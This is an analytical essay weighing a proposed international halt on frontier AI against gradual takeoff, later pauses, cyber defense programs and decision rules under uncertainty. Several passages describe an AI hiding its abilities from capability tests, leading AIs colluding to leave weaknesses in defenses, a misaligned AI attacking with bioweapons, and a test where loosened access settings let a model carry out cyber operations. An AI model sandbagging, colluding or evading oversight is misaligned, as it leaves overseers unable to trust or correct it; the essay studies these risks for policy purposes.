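Finke suggests raising the compute limit gradually. Five increases of 2.5-fold, a year apart, would put the world on roughly the path it would have followed without a halt, five years late. This is probably the best answer to overhang, but governments would have to keep the agreement working throughout those years. If the agreement has a fixed end date, they might also have to restrict developers' preparations for that date, which Finke warns would make the agreement harder to enforce.

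### Countries outside the agreement

Suppose a country that refuses to join the halt starts two years behind and keeps developing AI at the usual pace. It draws level after two years, and after five it is three years ahead. That lead could be decisive in a fast takeoff, but if progress is gradual it would be more like any other technological lead, which can ruin industries and worry military leaders without giving anyone control of the world.

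The estimate assumes that the country can get enough chips, which the agreement's export ban is meant to prevent. Finke assumes, pessimistically, that countries outside the agreement keep a much smaller but still meaningful ability to develop frontier AI. The exemption for existing models gives members some protection, but only until an outsider catches up with those models.

Members might also have legal grounds to leave. Under narrow conditions, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a country withdraw from a treaty after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks one likely such change is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have.

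### Powers that governments could abuse

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse the agreement's centralized AI infrastructure, monitoring of training runs, and tracking of researchers. At first these measures might affect only tens of thousands of researchers and the owners of large clusters. But because the limit on unmonitored chips would have to keep falling, a long halt could put ordinary businesses and individuals under surveillance.

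MIRI replies that an aligned superintelligence in a few people's hands would be a greater danger, but this argument is much stronger if takeoff is fast. If takeoff lasts fifteen years and several companies stay roughly level, no small group gets a sudden monopoly, and courts, competitors and voters have time to react. The risk of abuse by governments grows with the length of the halt.

Scher and colleagues propose narrow legal powers, transparency, and control by several countries as safeguards. They also cite precedents such as American nuclear inspections, limits on publishing nuclear research, and US government surveillance, including of people in the United States. These precedents show that a country can hold such powers and remain a democracy. The surveillance example is unlikely to reassure people who already worry about abuse.

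The exemptions may make matters worse, because some official has to decide whether a project counts as specialized AI and could favor the government's friends. Companies that already own models above the ceiling could also keep selling them, while newcomers could not legally train competitors of the same size. A halt would therefore protect today's leading companies from the competition that usually prevents a few companies from controlling a technology that develops gradually.

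### Warnings that nobody believes

If governments halt frontier AI development for ten years and no disaster happens, advocates will say the halt worked and opponents will say there was never any danger. The halt prevents the experiment that would settle the disagreement. If progress would have been gradual, the opponents would be right about those ten years, but if they win the argument, people may be less willing to listen to a later warning that is correct.

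It's impossible to quantify how much trust experts would lose, but skeptics already use failed predictions to dismiss new ones. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes critics who ask why people haven't learned from the case of radiologists, who were expected to be among the first to lose their jobs to AI but didn't. Exemptions that let people keep using the AI they are used to could make them resent a halt less, but won't stop them from concluding that the experts were wrong.

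### Pausing later

All these costs would be lower if governments let AI advance for some years and stopped it closer to the point where it becomes dangerous. The most detailed plan of this kind is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by six researchers who call their recommendation Plan A. They think companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years. In their scenario, it would arrive in 2030 without government action, but Plan A delays it until 2040.

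In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to the scenario, calls a joint American and Chinese regulatory regime the plan's linchpin. In the scenario, the two governments reach a deal in 2029. The Japanese technology site ITmedia describes the next steps in *Avoiding AI-Caused Ruin Requires a US–China Agreement*. Developers stop building new models in 2029, while everyone keeps using existing ones. By 2030 most countries have joined a consortium. From 2030 to 2035 the consortium allows AI to reach at most the level of top human experts. It keeps that cap through the end of 2039 while researchers learn to train honest AI and check that they have succeeded, and it relaxes the rules in 2040.

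The plan's other main parts are unusual. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies worldwide catch up with the frontier, and governments enter what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction," a standoff in which each side can destroy the other's computing power.

Openness is supposed to make up for people's inability to predict what AI will do. The subtitle of Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* expresses this hope as "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that." Under MIRI's halt, people would have to decide what is scary mostly from models that are already several years old. Plan A might also do some good even if governments carried it out badly. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote it, says in comments collected by Mowshowitz that verification and very strong transparency would be enough to go pretty far.

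ITmedia reports that by 2035 in the scenario, AI does about 85% of the work, the economy grows by around 100% a year, and each American receives roughly $1 million a year from the government. Gains this large are not a safe assumption for anyone who expects gradual progress. Mowshowitz, who takes the plan seriously without endorsing it, finds the projections too optimistic but not crazy, and thinks the plan could still work with much slower growth. The figures also aren't evidence that MIRI's halt would be cheap, because the scenario includes AI at the level of top human experts, which is far beyond anything MIRI would let developers build.

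A later pause also carries risk, because in Gan's model AI in use poses a danger every month, even if nobody trains anything stronger. Pausing at a high level of capability therefore means living for years with systems more dangerous than today's, although safety research gradually reduces the danger.

The overhang could also be larger. At the growth rate Gan assumes, compute would increase about a thousandfold during Plan A's five-year pause, and research would be 32 times as fast when the pause ended. In his main example, cooperation can last only 18.9 months, far less than five years.

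Plan A's openness may shorten that time further. If the lagging country has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months to catch up with a halted leader, compared with 12 in Gan's main example. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Helping dozens of companies catch up makes countries more evenly matched, which protects people from a monopoly but leaves less time to respond to cheating. The threat to destroy compute partly addresses this, since chips that both sides expect to lose are much less useful for breaking out. The threat works only if each government believes the other would carry it out.

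### Whether slow progress answers MIRI

Scher and colleagues reject waiting mainly because nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, so they want governments to stop development before anyone trains a dangerous system. Gradual progress weakens this argument. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, governments don't need to know exactly where the danger begins, because they can stop one model too late and probably still recover, as long as the developer has kept the weights secure and can withdraw the model. Governments can't recover this way once the weights are public, and in 2026 the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. A policy of pausing later therefore needs a rule, in place well before the pause, against releasing the weights of the most capable models. It also depends on tests that reveal what a model can do,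 and these would fail if a model hid its abilities, even if progress were gradual.

MIRI's practical objections to waiting are no weaker if progress is gradual. Scher and colleagues warn that while governments wait, AI chips will spread, the supply chain will become less concentrated, and countries may build large secret facilities. Gradual progress gives these changes more time to happen, because more years pass before anyone sees a reason to halt. Better methods add to the problem. If they cut the compute needed for a capability threefold each year, a run that takes 10,000 chips when it first becomes possible takes about 41 chips five years later.

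Slow progress may also speed up. In Gan's example, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months, but AI covers the second half of the capability scale in the last three months. If the same curve took fifteen years, the second half would take only two and a half years. That might be long enough to use an existing off switch, but probably not to negotiate, build and test one from nothing.

Slow progress weakens the case for halting now much more than the case for preparing now. Governments could register large clusters, develop inspection methods and agree on who may order a stop, while allowing development to continue. They would still need some of the monitoring powers that people fear, but they would give up far fewer of AI's benefits than under a halt and could learn from each new model. Scher and colleagues offer a staged version of their proposed agreement that begins with transparency and confidence-building.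 They also say that a pause of about five years might reduce risk substantially compared with the present race, though it might not be enough.

Nate Soares of MIRI is more pessimistic about learning along the way. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he says people working with AI on alignment will probably converge on wrong answers, and that the honest answer will probably be to back off. He doubts Plan A would work as written, but he thinks attempting it could produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down completely, a step he believes has a chance of working. This is a significant concession from a leading advocate of a halt, because the evidence would come from systems that MIRI's agreement would forbid.

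The AI Futures Project considered a complete shutdown, which it calls Plan S. According to Mowshowitz, the project's researchers are sympathetic to it but expect it to be unstable and hard to win support for. They prefer Plan A, which would keep development moving slowly and share the gains so that people have a reason to stay in the agreement. Plan A suits gradualists better than a shutdown does, although those who think superintelligence is far off may want neither plan, and Mowshowitz says they should oppose Plan A openly.

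### What could still justify a halt

Even if developers can fix every faulty model, people may slowly lose control of their societies. A company replaces its managers because AI is cheaper, and a ministry lets AI draft its rules because the drafts are better. Each decision is sensible and easy to reverse on its own. After twenty years of them, people may no longer have the jobs, skills or bargaining power they would need to reverse the whole process. The gradualist approach of finding and fixing faults doesn't help here, because no single failure alerts anyone to the problem.

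ITmedia reports that the AI Futures Project fears a future in which people who have lost their jobs to AI also lose their political and economic power and come to depend on a small number of rulers. Plan A might not prevent this, because its pause begins after AI has taken over most of the work, and people who live on a government dividend depend on whoever controls the government. Anyone who worries mainly about this danger has reason to want a much earlier limit, perhaps closer to MIRI's. But a limit on training wouldn't stop companies from replacing people with the AI they already have.

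Power could also become concentrated gradually. The AI Futures Project fears that a tiny group, or one person, might control the world's only superintelligences for some months. That is unlikely if many companies advance together, but a company with a small advantage could reinvest its profits every year until nobody could compete with it. Competition law, taxes on AI profits and wider ownership of AI companies would address this more directly than a halt, without protecting the existing leaders.

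Competition between countries might undermine these milder measures. A country that requires people to run its companies, courts and army could fall behind one that gives the work to AI, and fear of this could push every government to give up more human control than its citizens want. An international agreement would help even if takeoff were slow. It would have to limit the decisions that governments and companies hand over to AI, and inspectors couldn't check compliance by counting chips.

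## What a halt costs if defense has the advantage

The evidence so far neither establishes nor rules out that AI helps defenders more than attackers. If it does, a halt would harm security as well as the economy and science. It would stop work on better tools for finding software flaws, spotting outbreaks and speeding up vaccines, while criminals and hostile states kept every model whose weights are already public. Someone who expects defense to win in the end could fear even a halt that worked exactly as MIRI intends, because it might stop progress when AI can already find the flaws in a hospital's software but can't yet get them repaired quickly.

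### Two dates

People are exposed while attackers have a capability and defenders haven't finished deploying a defense against it. If the capability is finding serious software flaws automatically, defenders have to repair those flaws and get organizations to install the repairs. A halt shortens the period of exposure if it delays attackers more than defenders, and lengthens it if it delays defenders more.

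Here is an example with invented numbers. Without a halt, a developer trains a new model in month 6 and gives it to defenders at once. They need 12 months to fix the flaws and install the fixes, so they finish in month 18. Attackers get an equivalent model in month 10, four months after defenders, which is about the lag Epoch AI found for open-weight models in 2026. Each halt in the table lasts 24 months.

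| Situation | Attackers have the capability | Defenders finish | Months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | Month 10 | Month 18 | 8 |
| Halt in month 0, and defenders can do nothing until they get the model | Month 34 | Month 42 | 8 |
| Halt in month 0, and existing tools do half the defenders' work | Month 34 | Month 36 | 2 |
| Halt in month 7, and defenders keep using the model | Month 34 | Month 18 | 0 |
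| Halt in month 0, but attackers evade most of it | Month 16 | Month 42 | 26 |
| Attackers already have the capability, no halt | Month 0 | Month 18 | 18 |
| Attackers already have the capability, halt in month 0 | Month 0 | Month 42 | 42 |

A halt before the model exists delays the eight months of exposure but doesn't shorten them, unless defenders can use the time to do some of the work with the tools they have. The best time to halt is just after defenders get the model. Under MIRI's exemption for existing models, defenders could then keep using it while attackers went without, as long as the developer kept the weights secret and nobody reproduced the model with less compute.

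A halt does the most harm when attackers already have what they need and defenders are waiting for a better model, because each month of the halt leaves defenders exposed for another month.

The example follows only one capability. Without a halt, another model would arrive a few months later and find more flaws, perhaps before defenders had dealt with the first batch.

### Giving defenders a head start

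In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview before attackers. It withheld the model from general release and offered it, through a program called Project Glasswing, to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic argued that similar capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely.

Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

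Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing in June, including some in power, water and health care. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months. That would give the first partners a head start of roughly eight to 14 months. Anthropic also thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, at least a thousand times as many as already had them.

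In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a wider program with three levels of access, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Security teams, volunteers who maintain open-source software, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply for the lowest level. The highest is for a few organizations that test systems like power grids, and Anthropic vets them together with the US government.

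Repairs have been much slower than discoveries. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

Later counts show no better rate of patching. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The Italian site Punto Informatico, in *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, counts just over 9,300 patches and notes that the data came from only 33 organizations. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record of its own findings, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only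 15 fixes. Anthropic's own figures at the end of November were 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 open-source flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

These counts cover different sets of flaws, so the share repaired could be below 1% or as high as 14%. The counts probably miss some repairs, because maintainers don't announce every patch. Some of the findings were also wrong or unimportant. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. The security expert Bruce Schneier thought there was "something fishy" about the data and criticized Anthropic for withholding details. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

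All this makes a halt look less harmful to cyber defense than I would have expected. People are the bottleneck, and a halt on training wouldn't take away the models they already use. Those models work well when a company can repair its own code. Businesses used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A halt would also make some repairs less urgent, because a flaw that nobody has noticed for years is dangerous mainly if others are about to get a model that can find it.

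A halt would do more harm if the next models could take over the checking and patching that people now do by hand. That is quite likely, since many Glasswing partners already use Mythos to write patches. If Schneier is right about other models, attackers may already have much of the capability, so a halt would do little to delay them.

### Building defenses instead of halting

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He favors protective technologies that can run without a central authority. He would clean indoor air with filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light, monitor wastewater for new diseases, and develop vaccines that people can make locally and take as a nasal spray. He wants to have a vaccine within a month of a pandemic's start. For computers, he favors secure chips and software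 that isolates each program from the rest of the machine.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin gives rough figures for slowing airborne disease. Cleaner air might cut transmission fourfold, telling infected people immediately to quarantine might cut it threefold, and strengthening the immune system in the airways might cut it 1.5-fold. Together, these would cut transmission 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). A disease that would otherwise spread from each patient to 15 people would then spread to fewer than one, and would die out. If cleaner air cut transmission only twofold, each patient would still infect about 1.7 people and the disease would keep spreading.

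Open-source vaccines and air monitors are hard to make money from, so they need outside funding. Some of the projects Buterin cites were funded by Balvi, an organization that grew out of an accidental cryptocurrency windfall. In *d/acc* (2025), he asks for better ways to fund such work and suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it to cause a catastrophe. Liability would give every company a reason to improve its security, though a small hospital might not be able to afford the improvements or the damages.

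*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, focuses more on reducing the harm that an AI capability does once it has spread to a given extent than on inventing particular technologies. Society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. For cyberattacks on hospitals, that might mean prosecuting the attackers, securing the networks, and keeping backups and paper procedures so that treatment can continue. Governments would have to identify threats early and keep revising their response, and they and the organizations at risk would bear much of the cost.

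Bernardi and colleagues expect restrictions on AI to become less practical as more developers can build a given capability. They present adaptation as a complement to restrictions, so it competes with a halt mainly for money and political attention. Buterin goes further and thinks some spread of capabilities is useful, because defense becomes unrealistic when one developer gets far ahead and nobody else has comparable AI to defend with. MIRI worries more about capabilities spreading to terrorists. But Scher and colleagues call defensive technology and social resilience "noble aims", though they doubt these will be enough. Barnett and Scher also list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt. The two sides therefore have little reason to reject each other's work.

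Buterin himself thinks slowing superintelligence down would be good. If liability proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a single authorization for all of them each week. This "soft pause" would be much shorter than MIRI's halt, but in one way harsher on defenders, because it would shut down most of the chips that run existing models, with no way to exempt users such as hospitals.

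### Hardening the world during a halt

Advocates of a halt can reply that it gives people time to build these defenses with existing tools. This argument is most convincing for biology. Lamps, filters and wastewater monitoring depend much more on money and factories than on more capable AI, so a halt would delay few of them.

Buterin's hope of quickly putting sensors and filters in everybody's buildings depends on better AI. He is responding to AI 2027, a scenario in which superhuman AI covers much of the Earth with factories by 2030. If the strongest AI can do that, he argues, the second-strongest can install the sensors and filters. Under a halt, ordinary builders would install them on ordinary budgets, which could take decades.

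They might also lose their sense of urgency. Buterin thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacency. A halt could lead to complacency if it begins before most people feel threatened, but it might lead to the wartime effort if it follows a frightening incident.

Deadlines could replace some of the lost pressure. Software companies usually get 90 days to repair a flaw before the finder publishes it, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to allow only 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027. Shorter deadlines wouldn't help volunteer maintainers who are already overwhelmed unless somebody paid for more of them. Paying maintainers seems to me one of the cheapest ways to improve defense, with or without a halt.

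### Exempting defensive AI

A halt could also spare defensive AI. How much MIRI's exemption for specialized models would save depends on the field.

In biology, a halt that exempted narrow tools might preserve much of AI's defensive value. Inspectors can describe in a permit a program that only recognizes unfamiliar viruses in wastewater samples or proposes ingredients for a vaccine. They would still have to watch for tools that could design a pathogen as easily as a vaccine.

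Software is much harder. The most prominent defensive tool of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, came out of ordinary frontier development. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, describes it as a general-purpose model similar to Claude Opus 4.6. General ability helps because many flaws are differences between what a program does and what its author meant it to do, and recognizing them takes a broad understanding of people and their purposes. A small model trained only on code would probably miss many of them.

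An exemption would also have to separate defense from attack. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 made 50 attempts at complex cyber operations under each of several access settings. The usual restrictions blocked every attempt at the first prompt. Four attempts succeeded with the permissions for ordinary defenders, and 34 succeeded with those for professional teams that simulate attacks. Since the model was the same each time, a treaty that regulates training can't exempt defensive cyber models without also exempting offensive ones, and it would need separate rules about who may use them.

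Under a halt, improving existing models might preserve more of the benefit to defenders than training specialized ones. Developers could use the further training that MIRI's draft allows, about 28 hours on 1,000 H100s, to teach a model like Mythos to check its own findings and write patches that maintainers can accept with little work. Some of this training would probably also make the model a better attacker.

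Governments could go further and train one new frontier model for defenders alone, under heavy guard. That would preserve most of the defensive gains, but it would also take the risk that a halt is meant to prevent, because carefully vetting users doesn't keep the model itself from having the wrong goals.

### If the AI is the attacker

Even very strong defenses against human attackers might not stop a misaligned superintelligence, but Buterin thinks they could at least make its victory less certain. In AI 2027, an AI kills nearly everyone with a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed. Buterin replies that widespread monitoring would probably detect them, and that an AI already in a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

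Buterin admits that his plan works only if the AI does not control all the local authorities responsible for physical security, cannot hack every country's defenses at once, and does not persuade people that they have no need to defend themselves. If the leading AIs cooperate with one another, they could also leave weaknesses in the defenses they design. The plan works best when many comparable AIs serve different people and don't collude, and nobody knows how to guarantee that.

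A halt would partly help by preventing any one AI from getting far ahead while people install defenses. Buterin thinks a treaty on advanced hardware is probably the least intrusive and most robust way to slow risky AI. He mainly worries that armed forces, which he considers the primary source of risk, will demand an exemption. MIRI's draft doesn't exempt them, but it provides for lighter inspection of military sites. If armies used that to keep training AI in secret, a halt could hold back civilian defenders while the most dangerous developers continued.

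## Deciding without knowing how fast takeoff will be

Governments would have to accept or reject a halt before anyone knows how fast takeoff will be. Scher and colleagues think the choice is clear anyway, because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, especially compared with the much smaller risks that the nuclear industry guards against.

Scher and colleagues offer the 10% figure to readers who are less pessimistic than MIRI's research leadership, which would put the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response soon. They support the figure partly with a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Most respondents did not put the chance that high, and some may have been thinking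 of disasters that people would survive. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) adds that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to more than a one in 10,000 chance of death per year. By comparison, a 10% chance of extinction spread over 25 years is about 0.4% a year, roughly 40 times that limit. The essay *upper bounds on tolerable risk* collects such limits. One of its examples is the Citicorp Center, a skyscraper whose one in 16 chance of collapsing each year was unacceptable. The essay argues that people should tolerate much less risk when everyone's life is at stake and there are no second chances.

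That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle whether to halt. An engineer who finds a dangerous skyscraper can reliably remove most of the danger by strengthening or emptying it, whereas nobody knows how much of the danger from AI a halt would remove.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* explains that the risks to society from a nuclear plant were supposed to be comparable to or lower than those of competing ways to generate electricity. In 1980 the commission's advisers estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours. They proposed a limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear power. They also warned that spending too much on safety could cause economic instability, which has its own dangers.

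Earlier versions of the commission's policy also compared the cost of safety improvements with their benefit, at $1,000 for each unit of radiation exposure avoided. The commission dropped this guideline from its final policy in 1986 but kept the limits on deaths. MIRI can fairly cite this as a case of regulators setting a safety goal without a cost-benefit test. But the commission also kept the comparison with other sources of electricity, and the equivalent for AI is to compare the risk under a halt with the risk without one.

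### How much a halt has to achieve

Let f be the probability of a fast takeoff. A halt is worthwhile if

f × (risk reduction if fast) + (1 − f) × (risk reduction if slow) > cost

The loss is measured as a share of the future's total value, so losing 5% of that value counts the same as a 5% chance of losing all of it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a halt cuts the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 20% if takeoff is fast. Some risk remains because the halt might collapse or a secret project might succeed. If takeoff is slow, the halt raises the risk from 2% to 3%. It might do this by depriving people for ten years of AI that would have protected them from other catastrophes, if those have a 0.1% chance of happening each year. If f is 20%, the left side of the condition is

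0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × (−0.01) = 0.052

The halt is therefore worth giving up at most 5.2% of what is at stake. If the probability of a fast takeoff, f, is below about 3.2%, the halt isn't worthwhile even if it requires giving up nothing else, because the risk it adds in slow takeoffs outweighs the protection it provides in fast ones.

In this example, the overall risk is 11.6% without a halt and 6.4% with one, so the halt lowers the risk by 5.2 percentage points. Someone who looked only at the first number would credit the halt with more than twice that benefit. And 6.4% is still far more than a nuclear regulator would allow, so a strict limit on risk would rule out both options. Barnett and Scher avoid this problem by judging that every option except a halt carries an unacceptable risk, but this solution depends on the halt working well.

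The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Highest cost worth paying if f is 20% | f needed if the halt is free | f needed if it costs 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.2% | 3.2% | 6.5% |
| If fast, risk falls from 90% to 60% | 5.2% | 3.2% | 6.5% |
| If fast, risk falls from 50% to 5% | 8.2% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| If fast, risk falls from 50% to 40% | 1.2% | 9.1% | 18% |
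| If slow, risk rises from 2% to 7% | 2.0% | 14% | 17% |
| If slow, risk falls from 2% to 1% | 6.8% | Any | Any above zero |

In the second row, a fast takeoff is much more dangerous than in the original example, but the halt is exactly as valuable because it still lowers the risk by 30 percentage points.

The fourth row could describe a halt that has a 50% chance of holding. If it holds, the risk is 20%. If it collapses and a careless developer takes the lead, the risk is 60%. The average risk is therefore 40%. Doubts about enforcement can remove most of a halt's value, even for someone who is very afraid of AI.

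The value of f matters about as much. The highest acceptable cost rises to 11.4% if f doubles to 40%, and falls to 2.1% if f halves to 10%. The harm a halt does in slow takeoffs matters most when f is low. The cost of a halt depends on whose interests count, and can be much higher for someone who cares mainly about people alive today, as in a model by Nick Bostrom.

Takeoff speed matters in the example only because a halt does much more good if takeoff is fast. MIRI's researchers could reject that assumption. If the risk is 90% at either speed and a halt cuts it to 45%, the halt is worth 45% of what is at stake whatever f is. People who expect the worst failures to stay hidden throughout a slow takeoff should consider it dangerous too. What matters most for them is how likely people are to fail to correct their mistakes in time, for whatever reason.

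### How far apart the estimates are

Forecasts published in 2026 differ enough to reverse the decision on whether to halt. Ramez Naam thinks the feedback loop from AI to AI research is still far too weak to sustain itself, while Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that it will soon become self-sustaining. In the AI Futures Project scenario behind Gan's model, takeoff lasts only 18 months. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September, fears a rapid cycle of self-improvement, according to Axios.

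None of these is an estimate of f, and turning them into one takes a good deal of judgment. A reader persuaded by Naam might choose 3%, and one persuaded by the AI Futures Project might choose 50%. In the original example, the first reader should refuse a halt even if imposing it sacrificed nothing, while the second should accept one that sacrificed up to 14.5% of what is at stake.

Some of the disagreement may come from what people count as fast. Barnett and Scher assume only that takeoff will last less than ten years. Suppose there is a 20% chance that takeoff takes under three years and a 30% chance that it takes three to ten. Counting anything under ten years as fast, rather than under three, raises f from 20% to 50%. But if a halt removes 30 points of risk in the shorter takeoffs and only 10 in the longer ones, the average reduction is 18 points. The halt is then worth 8.5 points, and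 using the 30-point figure for all fast takeoffs would overstate its value as 14.5.

A government may not need a precise figure for f. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), recommends breakeven analysis when people know only a range. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, a government should adopt it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. If f is between 10% and 40%, the halt in the original example is worth between 2.1% and 11.4% of what is at stake. A government should accept the halt if it means giving up 1% of what is at stake and refuse it if it means giving up 15%. Breakeven analysis gives no answer at 5%, because that figure falls within the range.

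### Choosing without probabilities

Sunstein doubts that anyone can say whether the chance of AI doing horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. Economists call a situation Knightian uncertainty when people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. The term comes from Frank Knight, who distinguished such uncertainty from ordinary risk in 1921. Some economists, including Milton Friedman, denied that the distinction was valid, arguing that people's choices reveal the probabilities they have in mind. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers, but those choices don't show that the dogs know the odds.

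One rule for such cases is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. Suppose the halt in the original example itself causes a 5% loss. The worst case is a fast takeoff with or without the halt, but the halt lowers the risk in that case from 50% to 20%. Adding the 5% loss brings the total to 25%. Maximin therefore favors the halt, and would do so as long as the loss from halting were below 30%.

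Under another rule, minimax regret, a government compares each choice with what would have been best in hindsight and picks the one with the smallest worst-case shortfall. If it rejects the halt and takeoff is fast, it is 25 points worse off than if it had accepted. If it accepts and takeoff is slow, it is six points worse off than if it had refused, because the halt brings a 5% loss and adds a point of risk. The rule therefore favors accepting the halt.

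| Rule | Accept the halt if it costs less than | Same answer as expected value with f at |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 30% | 100% |
| Minimax regret | 14.5% | 50% |
| Expected value, f = 20% | 5.2% | 20% |

Neither rule really avoids the question of how likely a fast takeoff is. In this example, a government that follows maximin acts as if a fast takeoff were certain, and one that follows minimax regret acts as if the odds were even. Someone who thinks f is 5% would need a good reason to follow either rule.

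Treating the possibilities as equally likely has a different flaw, because the result depends on how we divide them. With two possibilities, fast and slow, f is 50%. Splitting slow takeoffs into slow and very slow lowers f to a third and the value of the halt from 14.5% to 9.3%, although nobody has learned anything about AI. Sunstein calls this method essentially arbitrary.

Maximin has a more serious defense, which Sunstein takes from the philosophers John Rawls and Stephen Gardiner. Rawls considers the rule most suitable when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and can hardly accept the worst outcome of the risky option. Gardiner builds a precautionary principle on these conditions and adds that the threat must be credible. In his example, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on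 the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, the extra $50 isn't worth the chance of being shot.

Superintelligence fits the first and third conditions fairly well. The second is harder to meet because AI might also bring extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, which Sunstein warns would be eliminated along with its worst cases. An advocate of a halt can reply that it would only delay these gains. That is a good reply for a five-year halt, but a weaker one for a 40-year halt, during which many of the people who might have benefited would die.

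Maximin is also a bad rule for a society that faces many dangers at once. Sunstein imagines a society that spends so much on the first potential catastrophe it faces, whose probability is unknown, that it has nothing left for a very bad outcome with a 90% chance of happening. A government that put nearly all its diplomatic effort into AI could similarly have too little left for nuclear weapons or pandemics.

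Sunstein would still use maximin in some cases, particularly when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and avoiding it requires little sacrifice. He also says that strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe are reasonable when it would be imprudent to "wait and learn", and he includes AI among his examples. Gradualists can accept this principle and still reject a halt, because they think developers will make AI safe by waiting and learning.

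### When precaution forbids both courses

Precautionary principles differ in how much weight they give to cost. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. Under this wording, a government still has to ask what a halt would cost and how well it would work. The 1998 Wingspread statement calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and includes no similar cost test.

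Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle, which forbids any activity that poses a credible threat of grave harm, can forbid every course, including the precaution itself. Developing superintelligence might kill everyone, but a halt might lead to a war over its enforcement, give governments permanent surveillance powers, or delay a needed vaccine. The principle would therefore forbid governments from either allowing AI development or stopping it.

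*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three reasons for Sunstein's own version of the precautionary principle, which applies only to catastrophes. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected harm from catastrophic losses. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. Governments may face uncertainty that they can't reduce to probabilities.

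The first two reasons apply well to a halt. Companies and investors would notice their losses immediately, while nobody could point to the people a halt had saved. This is a good reason to be suspicious when politicians say action can wait. But narrowing the principle to catastrophes doesn't fully answer the objection, since a military strike on a nuclear-armed state's data center could also cause one. The government still has to judge which catastrophe is more likely and how much worse one would be than the other.

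### Keeping options open

Because governments can lift a halt but cannot undo extinction, they have a reason to stop if they expect to learn something important while they wait, even when a long halt seems to sacrifice too much.

Suppose the halt in the original example costs 10% of what is at stake. With f at 20%, it is worth only 5.2%, so governments should refuse it. But suppose they could first pause briefly, at an extra cost of 1%, and find out whether takeoff will be fast. If it will be, they go on to the long halt and gain 20 points (the 30-point reduction in risk minus the 10% cost). If it won't be, they resume development. The expected gain is

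0.2 × 20 − 1 = 3 points

The short pause is worthwhile even though committing to the long halt at the start isn't. If the pause has only some chance of revealing how fast takeoff will be, and governments resume development when it doesn't, that chance has to be above 25% for the pause to be worthwhile.

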